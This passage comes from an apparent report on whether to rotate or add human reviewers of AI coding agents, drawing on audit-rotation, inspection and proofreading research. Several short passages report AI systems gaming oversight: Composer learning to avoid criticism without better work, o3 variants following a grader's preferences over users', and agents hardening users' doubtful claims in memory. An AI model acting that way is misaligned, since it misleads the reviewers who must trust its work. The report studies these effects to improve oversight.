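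A new inspector also examines the whole restaurant, including everything the previous inspector passed, but a new code reviewer rechecks older work only if the team asks.

More reported violations may not mean more real ones. Jin and Lee had no independent record of what was wrong in each restaurant, so they could not rule out that some of the new inspectors' extra reports were trivial or mistaken.

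### Can an agent tailor its work to a known reviewer?

An agent could tailor its work to a reviewer much more thoroughly than a restaurant can to an inspector, because it can store every comment the reviewer makes and check them before each submission. Little is known about whether agents do this in practice. No study in this report followed an agent through weeks of work for one code reviewer and then changed the reviewer. The evidence covers separate parts of the process, and much of it comes from simulated users or from conversations unrelated to code.

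Teams already store reviewers' preferences on purpose. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team at Microsoft that turned accepted review comments into written rules, which its agents read at the start of every session. In four weeks, the list grew from 5 rules to 18, 7 of which came from human reviewers. The researchers tracked nine kinds of error and saw none recur after adding a rule. But they studied one team with no comparison group, and they counted every later session, including any in which the agent had no opportunity to repeat the error.

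Such rules prevent real faults, but they cover only what somebody noticed. If the dedicated reviewer often comments on dates and never on loading times, the agent may have six rules about dates and none about loading times by week 20. The reviewer then finds little to criticize and approves the work, while the page gets slower. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know who the reviewer is and isn't trying to please anyone.

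Storing a preference doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 19 coding tasks based on real users' corrections. Agents satisfied 31.6% of the users' preferences without the corrections. A general memory system raised this to 42.5%, and giving the agents all the rules in writing raised it to 55%. Agents reached 70.1% when software also checked their work against the rules.

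In a further test with simulated users, their system cut one model's violations of user preferences from 100% to 39%, while its task score hardly changed (77.8 to 78.5). A reviewer who judged that work mainly by their own preferences would have seen a great improvement in an agent that was no better at the task. In a separate coding test, the system did improve the quality of the work, so adherence to preferences and quality can also improve together.

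An agent's memory can preserve a reviewer's mistakes as well as their preferences. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had a simulated user make a doubtful claim in one chat, then asked related questions in a new one. Agents relied on the claim 68.1% of the time if they had saved it in their notes, and 35.6% if they hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it. An agent could similarly record a reviewer's remark that "the billing tests look fine for now" as a note that the billing tests need no further work.

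Newer models did much better. GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 53% to 71% of cases, depending on the software that ran it, and GPT-6 Sol in 13% to 15%. But a saved note still more than doubled the rate among the newer models.

The effect also depends on the subject. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-5.2 gave up a correct answer for one that matched a user's earlier mistake. On moral questions, this happened 5.7% of the time when the model could read the earlier chat and 41.2% when it had only the notes from one memory system. On science and medical questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%. The researchers traced much of the problem to notes that recorded the user's opinion but left out the assistant's correction. Most questions about whether code works are closer to the science and medical questions than to the moral ones.

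Erasing the agent's memory whenever the reviewer changes could make the agent less accurate. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), removing all memories greatly reduced agreement with users' mistakes but made answers much less accurate. Removing only selected memories preserved more of the accuracy.

An agent could also adapt through training on people's approvals. Cursor trains its Composer model on how users respond to its edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer at one point learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the training. This shows that a model can learn to avoid criticism without doing better work, but Composer was learning from many users at once. Cursor is exploring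 versions for particular organizations, which would be closer to training on the responses of a known group of reviewers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a related tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The researchers gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, preferred. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, even on coding style. The study didn't test whether a model adapts to an individual person. If a model has learned to please graders in general, changing the human reviewer won't remove that tendency.

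Changing reviewers may be more useful for agents than for restaurants because agents can store rules. A restaurant with few staff may neglect one inspector's concerns to satisfy the next, but an agent can keep following old rules with little extra effort. If the team keeps the list of rules when the reviewer changes, the newcomer's concerns add to the predecessor's instead of replacing them. The newcomer should also read the list early, because subjects missing from it may have gone unchecked.

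## What rotating audit partners and audit firms costs and achieves

Financial auditing is closer than restaurant inspection to reviewing an agent's code, because an auditor has to understand the company first, while a restaurant inspector can start with a checklist. To judge whether a company has valued a warehouse of unsold goods correctly, for example, the auditor needs to know who buys the goods, how the company valued them in earlier years and why. Regulators also require auditors to rotate at fixed intervals, so researchers can compare the years before and after a change.

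In each annual audit, a lead partner from the audit firm directs a team of staff and takes responsibility for the conclusion. Rotation can mean replacing that partner or the whole firm.

### Why regulators make auditors change

A partner who works with the same finance director every year may come to trust explanations that a stranger would question. The term for this in EU law is the "familiarity threat". CEAOB's *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), a guideline from Europe's audit supervisors, cites it as the reason for limiting how long an auditor may audit the same company.

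Auditors may also be reluctant to overturn their own earlier judgments. Suppose a partner agreed two years ago that a company's inventory was worth $10 million, and now suspects it was never worth more than $6 million. Reporting this could force the company to correct its published accounts, and people would ask why the partner approved them. The partner would be more comfortable concluding that the inventory lost value recently, because the old accounts would then be correct. The partner could reach this conclusion honestly, since an argument that persuaded someone once will often persuade them again. A new partner can reconsider the valuation without defending the earlier one.

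The third reason is that the company under audit pays the auditor and can hire another firm if it dislikes the auditor's conclusions. TXCPA (2024), the Texas accountants' society, reports that Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued that compulsory rotation could take pressure off auditors because they would worry less about losing the client. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) describes how this pressure varies in Italy, where companies appoint audit firms for three years and can renew the appointment twice. An audit firm has a reason to please its client before each renewal, but not in the final three years.

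Changing the partner deals with only some of these problems. The new partner has no old friendships or past judgments to protect, but the audit firm still wants next year's fee. Changing the firm removes the old firm's incentive to keep the client, but the new firm soon has the same incentive.

Opponents reply that new auditors don't know where a company's accounts tend to go wrong, so they may miss errors that their predecessors would have caught. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified this loss of company-specific knowledge as one of the main concerns when it studied compulsory changes of audit firm at Congress's request. A fixed term may also discourage learning, because an auditor who must soon give up a client has less reason to get to know it. A code reviewer with a four-session term may likewise see less reason to spend 12 hours on study.

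### Limits on partners and limits on firms

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The rules that the SEC adopted the next year limit audit partners to five or seven consecutive years with a public company, depending on their role. Lead partners may serve for five years and must then stay off that company's audit for another five. Some small audit firms are exempt.

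The limit on a lead partner's years with a client still applies if the partner changes audit firms. PwC (2003) reproduces an example from the SEC's staff in which a lead partner joins a new firm after three years with a client and continues to lead that client's audit. The partner may stay only two more years, because the rule exists partly to give the client's accounts "a fresh look". A team worried about habituation to agents could likewise limit each person's total sessions with agents across all projects.

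The European Union limits how long both audit partners and audit firms can serve the same client. Its *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) applies to "public-interest entities", such as listed companies and banks. Article 17, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces, lets an audit firm serve one client for at most ten years. Countries may extend this to as many as 20 years if the company invites other firms to bid for the work. Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022) counted 18 European countries that allowed such an extension, most often for ten more years, or 20 in total.

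The United States has more than once considered limiting how long a firm can audit the same company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, asked for comments on the idea in 2011, but US regulators decided against it.

Changing the audit firm removes more knowledge of the client than changing the lead partner. A new partner keeps the firm's files and can keep most of the staff, while a new firm has to build up its own knowledge. But a new partner also uses the same methods and relies on the same staff, and so may well miss the same errors. A new firm's oversights are more likely to be statistically independent of the old firm's.

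### 2,385 partner changes in the United States

Until the late 2010s, US companies didn't have to name their lead audit partner publicly, so researchers had trouble telling when one had changed. Gipper, Hail and Leuz avoided this problem in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* by using confidential PCAOB data for 2008 to 2014. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), the data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. These clients made up about 46% of the companies registered with the SEC and about 85% of total market value.

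Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They looked at whether a year's accounts contained a misstatement (an error that came to light later), how often companies announced corrections to earlier accounts, and the level of accruals. Accruals are amounts that a company records before any cash changes hands. Many are estimates, such as how much customers will never repay, and managers can adjust them to make the accounts look better, so researchers often treat high accruals as a possible sign of a weak audit.

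On average, audit quality did not decline as partners approached the end of their five years. After a new partner took over, misstatements were no less likely and accruals did not fall. Companies did announce more corrections of earlier accounts in the first two years after a change, which was the only sign of a fresh look.

That exception fits the idea that people are reluctant to overturn their own judgments. But companies and regulators also find errors, so the new partner may not have prompted every extra correction. If new partners do find more old errors, this may be partly because each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing figures, so an old mistake about the warehouse is still in the numbers they have to check. A reviewer who takes over a codebase doesn't have to check the old code in this way.

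The results also don't show what would happen if partners stayed longer than five years. Gipper and colleagues concluded that either the five-year limit was short enough or US auditing was robust enough to prevent complacency. If the limit is the reason, removing it could allow the decline that the study didn't find. The study is good evidence that a partner's fifth audit is about as sound as the first, but not evidence for keeping a reviewer indefinitely.

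This differs from the pattern in Florida's restaurants, where returning inspectors reported fewer violations by their second visit. Auditors may keep looking because they work in teams and because errors can lead to lawsuits and penalties. The audit measures may also be too crude to show a modest decline.

CPA Practice Advisor also describes a smaller study by Huan Kuang, Robert Whited and colleagues, who searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for statements that a partner had left because of the five-year limit. They found 171 cases, including a few from correspondence with the SEC. They compared each company's accounts from the one or two years before the change with those from the one or two years after. Quality didn't decline as partners stayed longer or improve when new ones arrived, and there was some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely after a change.

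The researchers urged caution about that last result. If 5% of companies misstate their accounts in a normal year, about nine of the 171 would do so. If new partners prevented a third of those cases, six would remain, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Companies also rarely disclose why a partner left, so the 171 may not be typical. The study is weak evidence that rotation does harm, but it does not support the idea that a fresh look produces a large improvement.

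### Shadowing the outgoing partner

Audit firms know years in advance when a partner must rotate off a client, and they prepare for it. Gipper and colleagues found evidence of shadowing, in which the incoming partner works alongside the outgoing one before taking over. The successor can learn how the client operates and which estimates need attention while the outgoing partner is still responsible for the audit.

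Shadowing makes the results of partner rotation harder to interpret. If the incoming partner does some of the learning in the year before the change, comparing hours before and after will understate the extra work the change creates. A partner who has spent months watching a predecessor also no longer brings an entirely fresh view. Gipper suggested that firms' efforts to avoid disruption may explain why the study found so little benefit from a fresh look. Those efforts may have protected quality during the handover but also passed on the predecessor's view of the client.

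Firms also put more effort into high-risk and complex clients, so the changes most likely to go wrong received the most help. The finding that quality held up on average therefore applies to changes that firms planned and spent money on. It is weak evidence of what happens when a reviewer is replaced abruptly, without a planned handover.

Continuity among the staff seems to matter as well. When several members of the audit team were new to a client at the same time, the transition appeared more disruptive, and effects on quality were more likely. A new partner can ask staff who worked on last year's audit for help, but has no one to ask if the staff are new too. For a software team with two regular reviewers, this is a reason to replace them at different times. In a 40-week project, one could leave after week 15 and the other after week 30, so each newcomer would join an experienced colleague.

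### Who pays for the extra hours

Gipper and colleagues found that audit firms worked more hours for lower fees immediately after a mandatory partner change. Hours then fell over the new partner's term, and fees later rose.

*Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017) reports that fees were significantly higher just after a mandatory partner change and that companies waited longer for their audit reports. The effects persisted in later partner changes at the same audit firm, which suggests that knowledge held by the firm doesn't fully replace what the departing partner knew.

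The longer waits and longer hours in the two studies both suggest that rotation creates extra work, but the studies differ on whether the client or the audit firm paid for it. One likely reason is that they examined different audit firms. Gipper and colleagues studied only the six largest, whereas the increases in the 2017 study were larger at firms outside the four largest and in offices that didn't specialize in the client's industry. A large firm may be able to absorb the cost of a transition to keep a valuable client, while a smaller one has to charge for it. Local competition may also matter, since Gipper and colleagues found that the effects of rotation varied with it.

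The studies may also have identified partner changes differently. Gipper and colleagues had the regulator's non-public records. A study that has to infer some changes will probably misdate a few, and may then attribute the effects of other events to rotation.

The hours are the more relevant result for a team reviewing an agent's work. The reviewers usually work for the same organization as the people running the agent, so that organization pays for a newcomer's study time.

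### More corrections before and after a change in China

The best evidence for rotating partners comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses data on audit adjustments, which are corrections a company makes to its accounts as a result of the audit, before publishing them. These data are closer to a count of the errors auditors caught than any of the US measures.

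Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the incoming partner's first year, as expected if a fresh look helps. But they were also more frequent in the departing partner's final year, before anyone new had arrived. The usual explanation is that departing partners know a successor will soon review their work, so they have a reason to deal with doubtful items first.

If that is right, part of the benefit of rotation comes from the person who knows the client best. A software team could try to get the same effect by telling a dedicated reviewer in week 1 that a colleague will read the project in week 20. A reviewer who has let the page's loading limit creep upward then has a reason to look at it again in week 18. The team would lose this part of the benefit if it replaced the reviewer without notice.

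More adjustments don't always mean a better audit. The company's draft accounts may have been worse in those years, or a new partner may have insisted on trivial adjustments to appear thorough, as some newly hired inspectors in Florida perhaps did. Still, the company had to change its accounts each time, so adjustments are probably more meaningful than violations recorded on an inspector's form.

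The Chinese and American results can both be correct. Adjustments remove errors before the company publishes its accounts, while misstatements are errors that remain after the audit and are discovered later. Misstatements are rare, so a new partner could catch noticeably more errors without a clear change in the number of misstatements. Chinese companies and auditors also work under different rules and pressures, and a fresh look may be more useful there.

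Incoming audit partners in China aren't always independent of the partners they replace. CUHK Business School describes close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors, which raise doubts about how well rotation prevents fraud. A successor who owes their career to the outgoing partner may be nearly as reluctant to overturn past judgments as the partner who made them. The same could happen on a software team if a senior engineer hands a project to someone they manage.

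China also lets partners return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. Returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favorably. By contrast, FDA investigators who returned after someone else's visit were associated with a lower risk of recalls.

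One possible reason for the difference is that a company has some influence over who audits it, while a medical device plant can't choose its FDA investigator. A company that found the interim partner too strict may have wanted the old one back. On a software team, the person most eager to get the agent's changes approved shouldn't decide whether to bring back a former reviewer.

### Changing the whole firm

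Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, long before the rest of the EU. Critics of such rules predict that the outgoing firm will stop making an effort, that clients will pay more, and that the incoming firm will do poor work until it learns the client's business. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) tested these predictions with Italian data on fees and hours.

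Outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year and didn't reduce their effort or quality. Incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less, so they earned about 28% less per hour (0.84 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 0.72). Their higher fees in later years exceeded the initial discount, so a client that looked only at the first year's bill would have mistakenly thought that changing firms saved money.

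Audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of audit firm than in later years. Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support compulsory firm rotation. Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule* also reports their warning that the consequences could be worse in a larger market such as the United States, where the rule might change how accounting firms organize themselves.

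Inexperience is the obvious explanation for the weak audits in the first three years, but those years are also the firm's first term, when it hopes for a renewal. The later years include the final term, when no renewal is possible, so some of the improvement may come from greater freedom to disagree with the client rather than greater knowledge. The comparison also covers only firms that had to leave by year nine, so it doesn't show how good an audit would be in year 20.

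GAO's earlier survey of US audit firms and companies found similar concerns about costs. TXCPA reports that nearly all the larger audit firms that responded expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%. About 79% of the larger audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies that responded believed changing firms raises the risk of an audit failure in the early years. Most also thought mandatory firm rotation would do little to relieve the pressure on the lead partner, contrary to Turner's argument.

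These predictions came from organizations that stood to lose from the rule. The cost estimate has held up fairly well, since the 17% increase in hours in Italy is not far below 20%. The belief about audit failures is harder to check, because failures are rare. GAO itself was fairly certain that costs would rise but found the benefits "harder to predict and quantify", according to IAS Plus' *GAO study on audit firm rotation* (2003). It concluded that compulsory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent.

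Italy later added compulsory partner changes, so researchers could compare partner and firm rotation in one country. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, summarizes a study with Jo Horton and Gilad Livne that covered 2006 to 2012. Changing the partner appeared to improve both earnings-based measures of quality and investors' confidence in the reported figures. They detected no additional benefit from changing the firm.

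This suggests that a new person in charge can help even when the staff and files stay the same. But every company in the study also had to change audit firms periodically, and the researchers note that partner changes may work only because of that requirement. A partner who expects a rival firm, rather than a colleague, to inspect the files in three years may be more careful.

### How far agent reviewers resemble auditors

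Changing the reviewer on an agent's project replaces one person, as changing an audit partner does. But if that person was the only reviewer, it also resembles changing the audit firm, because no staff remain who know the earlier work.

| | Audit partner changes | Audit firm changes | Agent's only reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others who checked earlier work | Mostly stay | Leave | There are none |
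| Records of earlier checks | Stay | Mostly stay with the old firm | Stay in the repository |
| Who pays the reviewer | The company under audit | The company under audit | The reviewer's employer |

The evidence that quality survives a change of partner therefore applies best to projects where at least one other person knows the code. For projects with a single reviewer, the better comparison may be the audits where several people started at once. Good records and a planned handover can make up some of the difference.

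The argument about fees mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. An agent can't dismiss its reviewer or offer next year's contract, so rotation isn't needed to make the reviewer independent of it. Reviewers may still depend on a manager who wants the project to finish early. Rotation doesn't remove that pressure if the new reviewer reports to the same manager, much as a new audit partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Having someone outside the project choose the reviewer and judge their performance would address the problem more directly.

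The risk that auditors grow too familiar with a client partly applies to people who review AI agents. A reviewer can come to trust an agent's explanations and may be friends with the engineers who give it instructions, though there is no finance director to befriend, as there is in an audit.

Reluctance to overturn earlier approvals carries over most fully to agent review, because it doesn't depend on money or friendship. It may be stronger in software, because a fault can become harder to correct as the agent builds on it. If the reviewer accepted a poor database design in week 8, correcting it in week 9 might take the agent an hour, but by week 30 dozens of features may depend on it. A fast agent shortens the repair, but somebody still has to review all the changes.

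A team can check for this reluctance by recording who approved the code each time someone finds a fault in it. If reviewers report many faults in code that others approved and almost none in their own, they may be avoiding their old decisions. The team has to allow for how much old code each person reads, since newcomers read more of it while learning the project. The team can also make mistakes easier to admit by treating a reopened approval as a normal part of the job and not as a mark against the reviewer.

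Rotation also adds proportionally much less work in auditing than in agent review, because audit terms last for years. If a new audit firm works 17% more hours in the first of nine years and normal hours after that, the change adds about 2% to the total. In the running example, with 10% of project knowledge going stale between sessions, a single change of reviewer adds 6%, and four ten-session terms add 18%. Even if the benefits of audit rotation clearly outweighed its drawbacks, that wouldn't justify changing an agent's reviewer every ten weeks.

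It isn't obvious how to convert an audit term into review sessions. A lead partner who serves five years completes five audits, each of which can occupy a team for months. A weekly reviewer completes five sessions in five weeks and spends only 15 hours on them. If familiarity grows with the number of approvals, five years of auditing corresponds to a very short term for a code reviewer. If it grows with hours worked or time elapsed, 40 weeks may be well within the range where audit partners showed no decline.

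The audit studies are least useful for estimating how many faults each reviewer misses, which is what matters most to a software team. Accruals and misstatements are indirect signs of what happened during an audit, and they can stay the same while auditors' attention changes. Software teams can measure missed faults more directly by tracing a fault that appears in week 30 to the session in which someone approved it, or by comparing how many planted errors a reviewer finds in the third session and in the twentieth.

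## Adding a fresh reader to a standing reviewer

A team that adds a fresh reader instead of replacing the standing reviewer keeps that reviewer's knowledge of the project but pays for two people's time. To justify the expense, the fresh reader has to find enough errors that the standing reviewer missed.

### How many errors two readings leave

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of errors that two readers would each catch alone, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is

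(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss if their misses were statistically independent. The second adds the errors they both miss because they tend to overlook the same things. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for pairs of AI models that both accept a false claim.

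All the inputs in this example are assumptions. The standing reviewer catches 60% of errors and misses 40%. If the same person rereads the work with the same catch rate, and the correlation between misses on the two readings is r = 0.7, the two readings together miss 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.24 ≈ 33% of errors. A newcomer who knows the project less well catches only 45%, but if the correlation between the two people's misses is r = 0.1, together they miss 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.244 ≈ 24%.

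The newcomer does better on the second reading because only the errors missed on the first reading still matter. The standing reviewer catches 60% of errors on a first reading but only 18% of the remaining ones on a second. The newcomer's rate falls much less, from 45% of all errors to 39% of the remaining ones.

The result reverses when the correlation is above r = 0.44, where the newcomer finds fewer new errors than the standing reviewer would by rereading. At r = 0.74, the highest value possible with these catch rates, the newcomer catches only errors the standing reviewer has already caught.

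### Why strangers miss the same errors

Two reviewers who have never met will still miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy, so that any reader catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that any reader catches 30%. Each reader catches 60% overall. Two readers working separately both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of the total. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only 16%. The correlation between their misses is therefore about 0.38, even though neither reader has influenced the other.

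Differences in knowledge lower the correlation. Suppose half of the errors require project knowledge, like the change of units that broke the billing program. The standing reviewer catches 80% of these and 40% of the others, perhaps because repetition has dulled the routine checks. The newcomer catches 20% of the errors that require project knowledge and 70% of the others. Their overall rates are still 60% and 45%, but together they miss only 17% of errors, and r is about −0.2. The assumed value of 0.1 lies between these two cases and is optimistic for a newcomer whose knowledge resembles the standing reviewer's.

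A team can also miss more errors if it chooses a second reader mainly for being different from the first. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available AI models judge true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed (9.8% and 8.9%). With another method, pairs from different families accepted slightly more false claims than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%), although their errors were again less correlated. How often each model was wrong mattered at least as much as how similar the models were. In the example, raising the newcomer's catch rate from 45% to 55% would reduce the errors left from 24% to 20%, while removing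 the remaining correlation would reduce them only to 22%.

Shared information can eliminate the benefit of separate readers. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) examined panels of three AI reviewers in which two votes decided the outcome. Without a shared fault, a panel failed on at most about 1% of unsafe tasks. When all three reviewers relied on the same faulty retrieved documents, it failed on 96.7%. Given the bad documents, the reviewers' failures were still independent of each other. Each of two members failed 87.3% of the time, and both failed 76.2% of the time, which is 0.873 squared. A standing reviewer and a newcomer face a similar problem if they both trust the same wrong entry in a decision log, even if they work separately.

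*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one company's AI model reviews code by another's, the models' errors may overlap less, but without a written specification the reviewer is still "checking code against code, not code against intent". A human newcomer who reads only the agent's code has the same problem, and should also get the original requirements.

### Is the newcomer worth the extra hours?

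Suppose ten sessions of the agent's work contained 20 errors and the standing reviewer caught 12, leaving 8. Suppose also that the standing reviewer needs 8 hours to reread the work, while a newcomer needs 12 hours to learn the project and 8 to read the work. The standing reviewer would find about 1.4 of the remaining errors in those 8 hours, and the newcomer would find about 3.1 in 20 hours.

The newcomer finds about 1.7 more errors than the standing reviewer would by rereading, but takes 12 more hours. The extra time is worthwhile if finding an error in the second reading, instead of later, saves more than about 7.2 hours. If it saves between 5.6 and 7.2 hours, rereading is the better choice, and below 5.6 hours neither second reading saves more time than it takes.

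The answer depends heavily on the correlation, which is the input a team is least likely to know. In the table, the correlation for rereading stays at 0.7, and only the correlation for the newcomer varies.

| Newcomer's correlation with the first reading | Errors the newcomer finds, out of 8 | Hours a catch must save for the newcomer to be the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
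| 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | Rereading finds more |

Many errors, such as a misaligned button, would take less than 7 hours to fix no matter when someone found them. But an unnoticed change of units in the billing data could take weeks to sort out, so a team might reasonably add a fresh reader for the billing code but not for the page layout.

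The calculation omits the benefit of having a newcomer who could take over if the standing reviewer leaves. It also omits the time people spend on comments that turn out not to matter.

### Second inspections by different people

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested second readings on real work in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. Over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, professional developers did 88 inspections of a new compiler for a telephone switching system. The researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four people would inspect each piece of code, and whether a second group would inspect it too. Nobody served in both groups, so the second group always read the code afresh.

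Adding a second person to a lone reader increased the number of defects found, and it made no difference whether the two worked as a pair or inspected the code separately. Using four people brought no further detectable gain, whether they formed one group or two pairs.

The separate groups found almost none of the same defects, but this is weak evidence of a very low correlation. The pieces of code averaged about 300 lines, and inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or three to four in a piece that size. Readers who each find one or two defects out of a handful will often find different ones by chance.

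Two pairs together found no more defects than one pair did, although they should have found more if the pairs were finding different ones. The samples may have been too small to detect the difference. Or each pair may have tried less hard because it knew another would read the same code, though Porter and colleagues didn't test this.

Only 18% of the issues recorded at the inspection meetings were true defects, while 60% concerned style or readability and 22% were false alarms. At that rate, a newcomer who finds 3.1 real errors also makes about 14 other comments. If each takes ten minutes to settle, they add more than 2 hours to the newcomer's 20. An agent that acts on mistaken comments could add more.

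### Second inspections by the same people

Two papers cover reinspection by the original readers. In *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000), 31 teams reinspected a software requirements document after the defects found in the first inspection had been removed. The results strongly supported reinspection as an option. *Investigating the cost-effectiveness of reinspections in software development* (Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger, 2001) weighs the benefits of reinspection against its costs, using an experiment with 31 student teams. The second inspection was significantly less beneficial than the first, but for most teams its benefits still exceeded its costs under cautious assumptions.

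A smaller gain from the second reading is expected, since fewer defects remain and the easy ones are gone. In the example above, the standing reviewer finds 12 errors on the first reading and 1.4 on the second, and the second reading can still be worthwhile. The Vienna results are therefore a good reason not to dismiss rereading. They can't show that a newcomer would have done better, because no outside team reinspected the same document. The study by Porter and colleagues lacked the other half of the comparison, because no group inspected the same code twice. A team therefore has no direct measurement to replace the assumed correlations of 0.7 and 0.1.

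### Proofreading familiar text

Experiments on proofreading have mostly found that familiarity with a text helps readers notice errors, contrary to what most people would guess. *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy and Begin, 1984) reports that readers detected errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. A further experiment suggested that they processed the text more efficiently, without skipping over its appearance or meaning.

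In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead (1992) had people cross out misspellings while reading the same text four or five times. The readers got faster each time and caught errors at least as well as before. In the five experiments of *Processing changes across reading encounters*, familiarity also helped readers notice real words that were wrong in their context.

Studies of how well people check their own writing have mixed results. People who spent 30 minutes writing an essay and proofread it 20 minutes later caught fewer errors than they did in a stranger's essay. But people who had first read an error-free copy of a stranger's essay caught more errors in it than people who hadn't read it before. A repeat with a two-week gap suggested that people did worse on their own essays because they were extremely familiar with them, not because they had written them. In *Is Familiarity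 the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, however, 36 participants searched for a target letter in their own essay and in someone else's, and missed fewer in their own.

Someone who reviews an agent's code without writing any of it is closer to the people who had previewed a stranger's essay. The experiments therefore suggest that a standing reviewer is better than a fresh one at spotting new errors in familiar code. They are less useful for judging how well a standing reviewer can reread ten sessions of approved work, where the task is to find errors the reviewer has already missed. In *Fluent Rereading*, the misspellings were different every time, so nobody had to find an error that they had already passed over. The experiments also lasted minutes or weeks, and participants were told to search for mistakes, so the results don't show whether scrutiny slowly declines over months of approvals.

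### Arrangements that combine continuity and a second reader

Several professions keep someone who knows the work and add someone new to it. In audits of US public companies, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the audit team, usually another partner, examines the team's main judgments and must approve the audit before the firm issues its report. A recent lead partner on the same audit generally can't take the role, so the review goes to someone with no earlier judgment to defend. It takes a fraction of the hours of a second audit because the reviewer relies largely on what the team wrote down, but this means a problem the team never noticed may not come up. The reviewer also usually works for the same firm, which wants to keep the client.

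For a software project, the equivalent of a fresh reader is a colleague who examines only the decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as the database design. The colleague should choose some of these from the code, because a list made entirely by the standing reviewer would leave out any decision that nobody recognized as important.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally for no more than seven years at one site. It also sends specialist teams to inspect subjects such as fire protection. The residents know how the plant usually runs, while the visitors bring deeper expertise and can compare the plant with others they have seen. But the visitors see the plant only briefly and may depend on the residents and plant staff to tell them where to look.

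In the running example, a newcomer's visit after every ten sessions would take 20 hours, or 80 hours over the project. Replacing the reviewer every ten sessions brings in three newcomers, who spend only 36 hours in total learning the project. The visits take longer mainly because the visitor rereads ten weeks of work that the standing reviewer has already approved, which a replacement doesn't do. A team could reduce the hours by inviting the same visitor back. If 10% of project knowledge goes stale each week, the visitor would need about 8 hours to catch up after ten weeks away, so four visits would take about 67 hours. The visitor is no longer a fresh reader by the second visit, but the records of medical device inspections suggest that someone who returns after a gap may keep more distance than someone who never left.

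*An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) describes an enterprise that assigned a group of 20 inspectors to each of its periodic code inspections. The inspectors' output varied widely. In the first half of 2021, the most productive one identified 112 defects, 14 of them major. Several inspectors said they had been assigned to the task, and the report treats engagement as one of its main lessons. By the time of the inspections, some of the code was hard to change, and its authors disagreed with the inspectors about how serious the defects were. A visiting reader needs time set aside for the work, and somebody has to be able to settle disputes over severity.

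Code-hosting services let a team block a change until both the owner of the files and a second person approve it. The owner can recognize a conflict with an earlier decision, and an outsider can ask why that decision made sense. Both review every change before the merge, when errors are easiest to fix. However, the outsider can see that the owner has approved and may just add a second approval. The second approval is more informative if the outsider comments first or without seeing the owner's comments. On an agent's project, the team would probably reserve the rule for risky parts of the code. At the reading speed assumed above, a second person would need 32 hours to read all 40 sessions, plus about 59 hours to learn the project and keep up with it if 10% of project knowledge goes stale each week.

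When two reviewers start and leave at different times, someone who knows the project's recent history always remains. But if they alternate sessions to save time, only one person reads each change. Even if both read every change, they will probably come to miss more of the same problems unless they read separately.

### When each reader relies on the other

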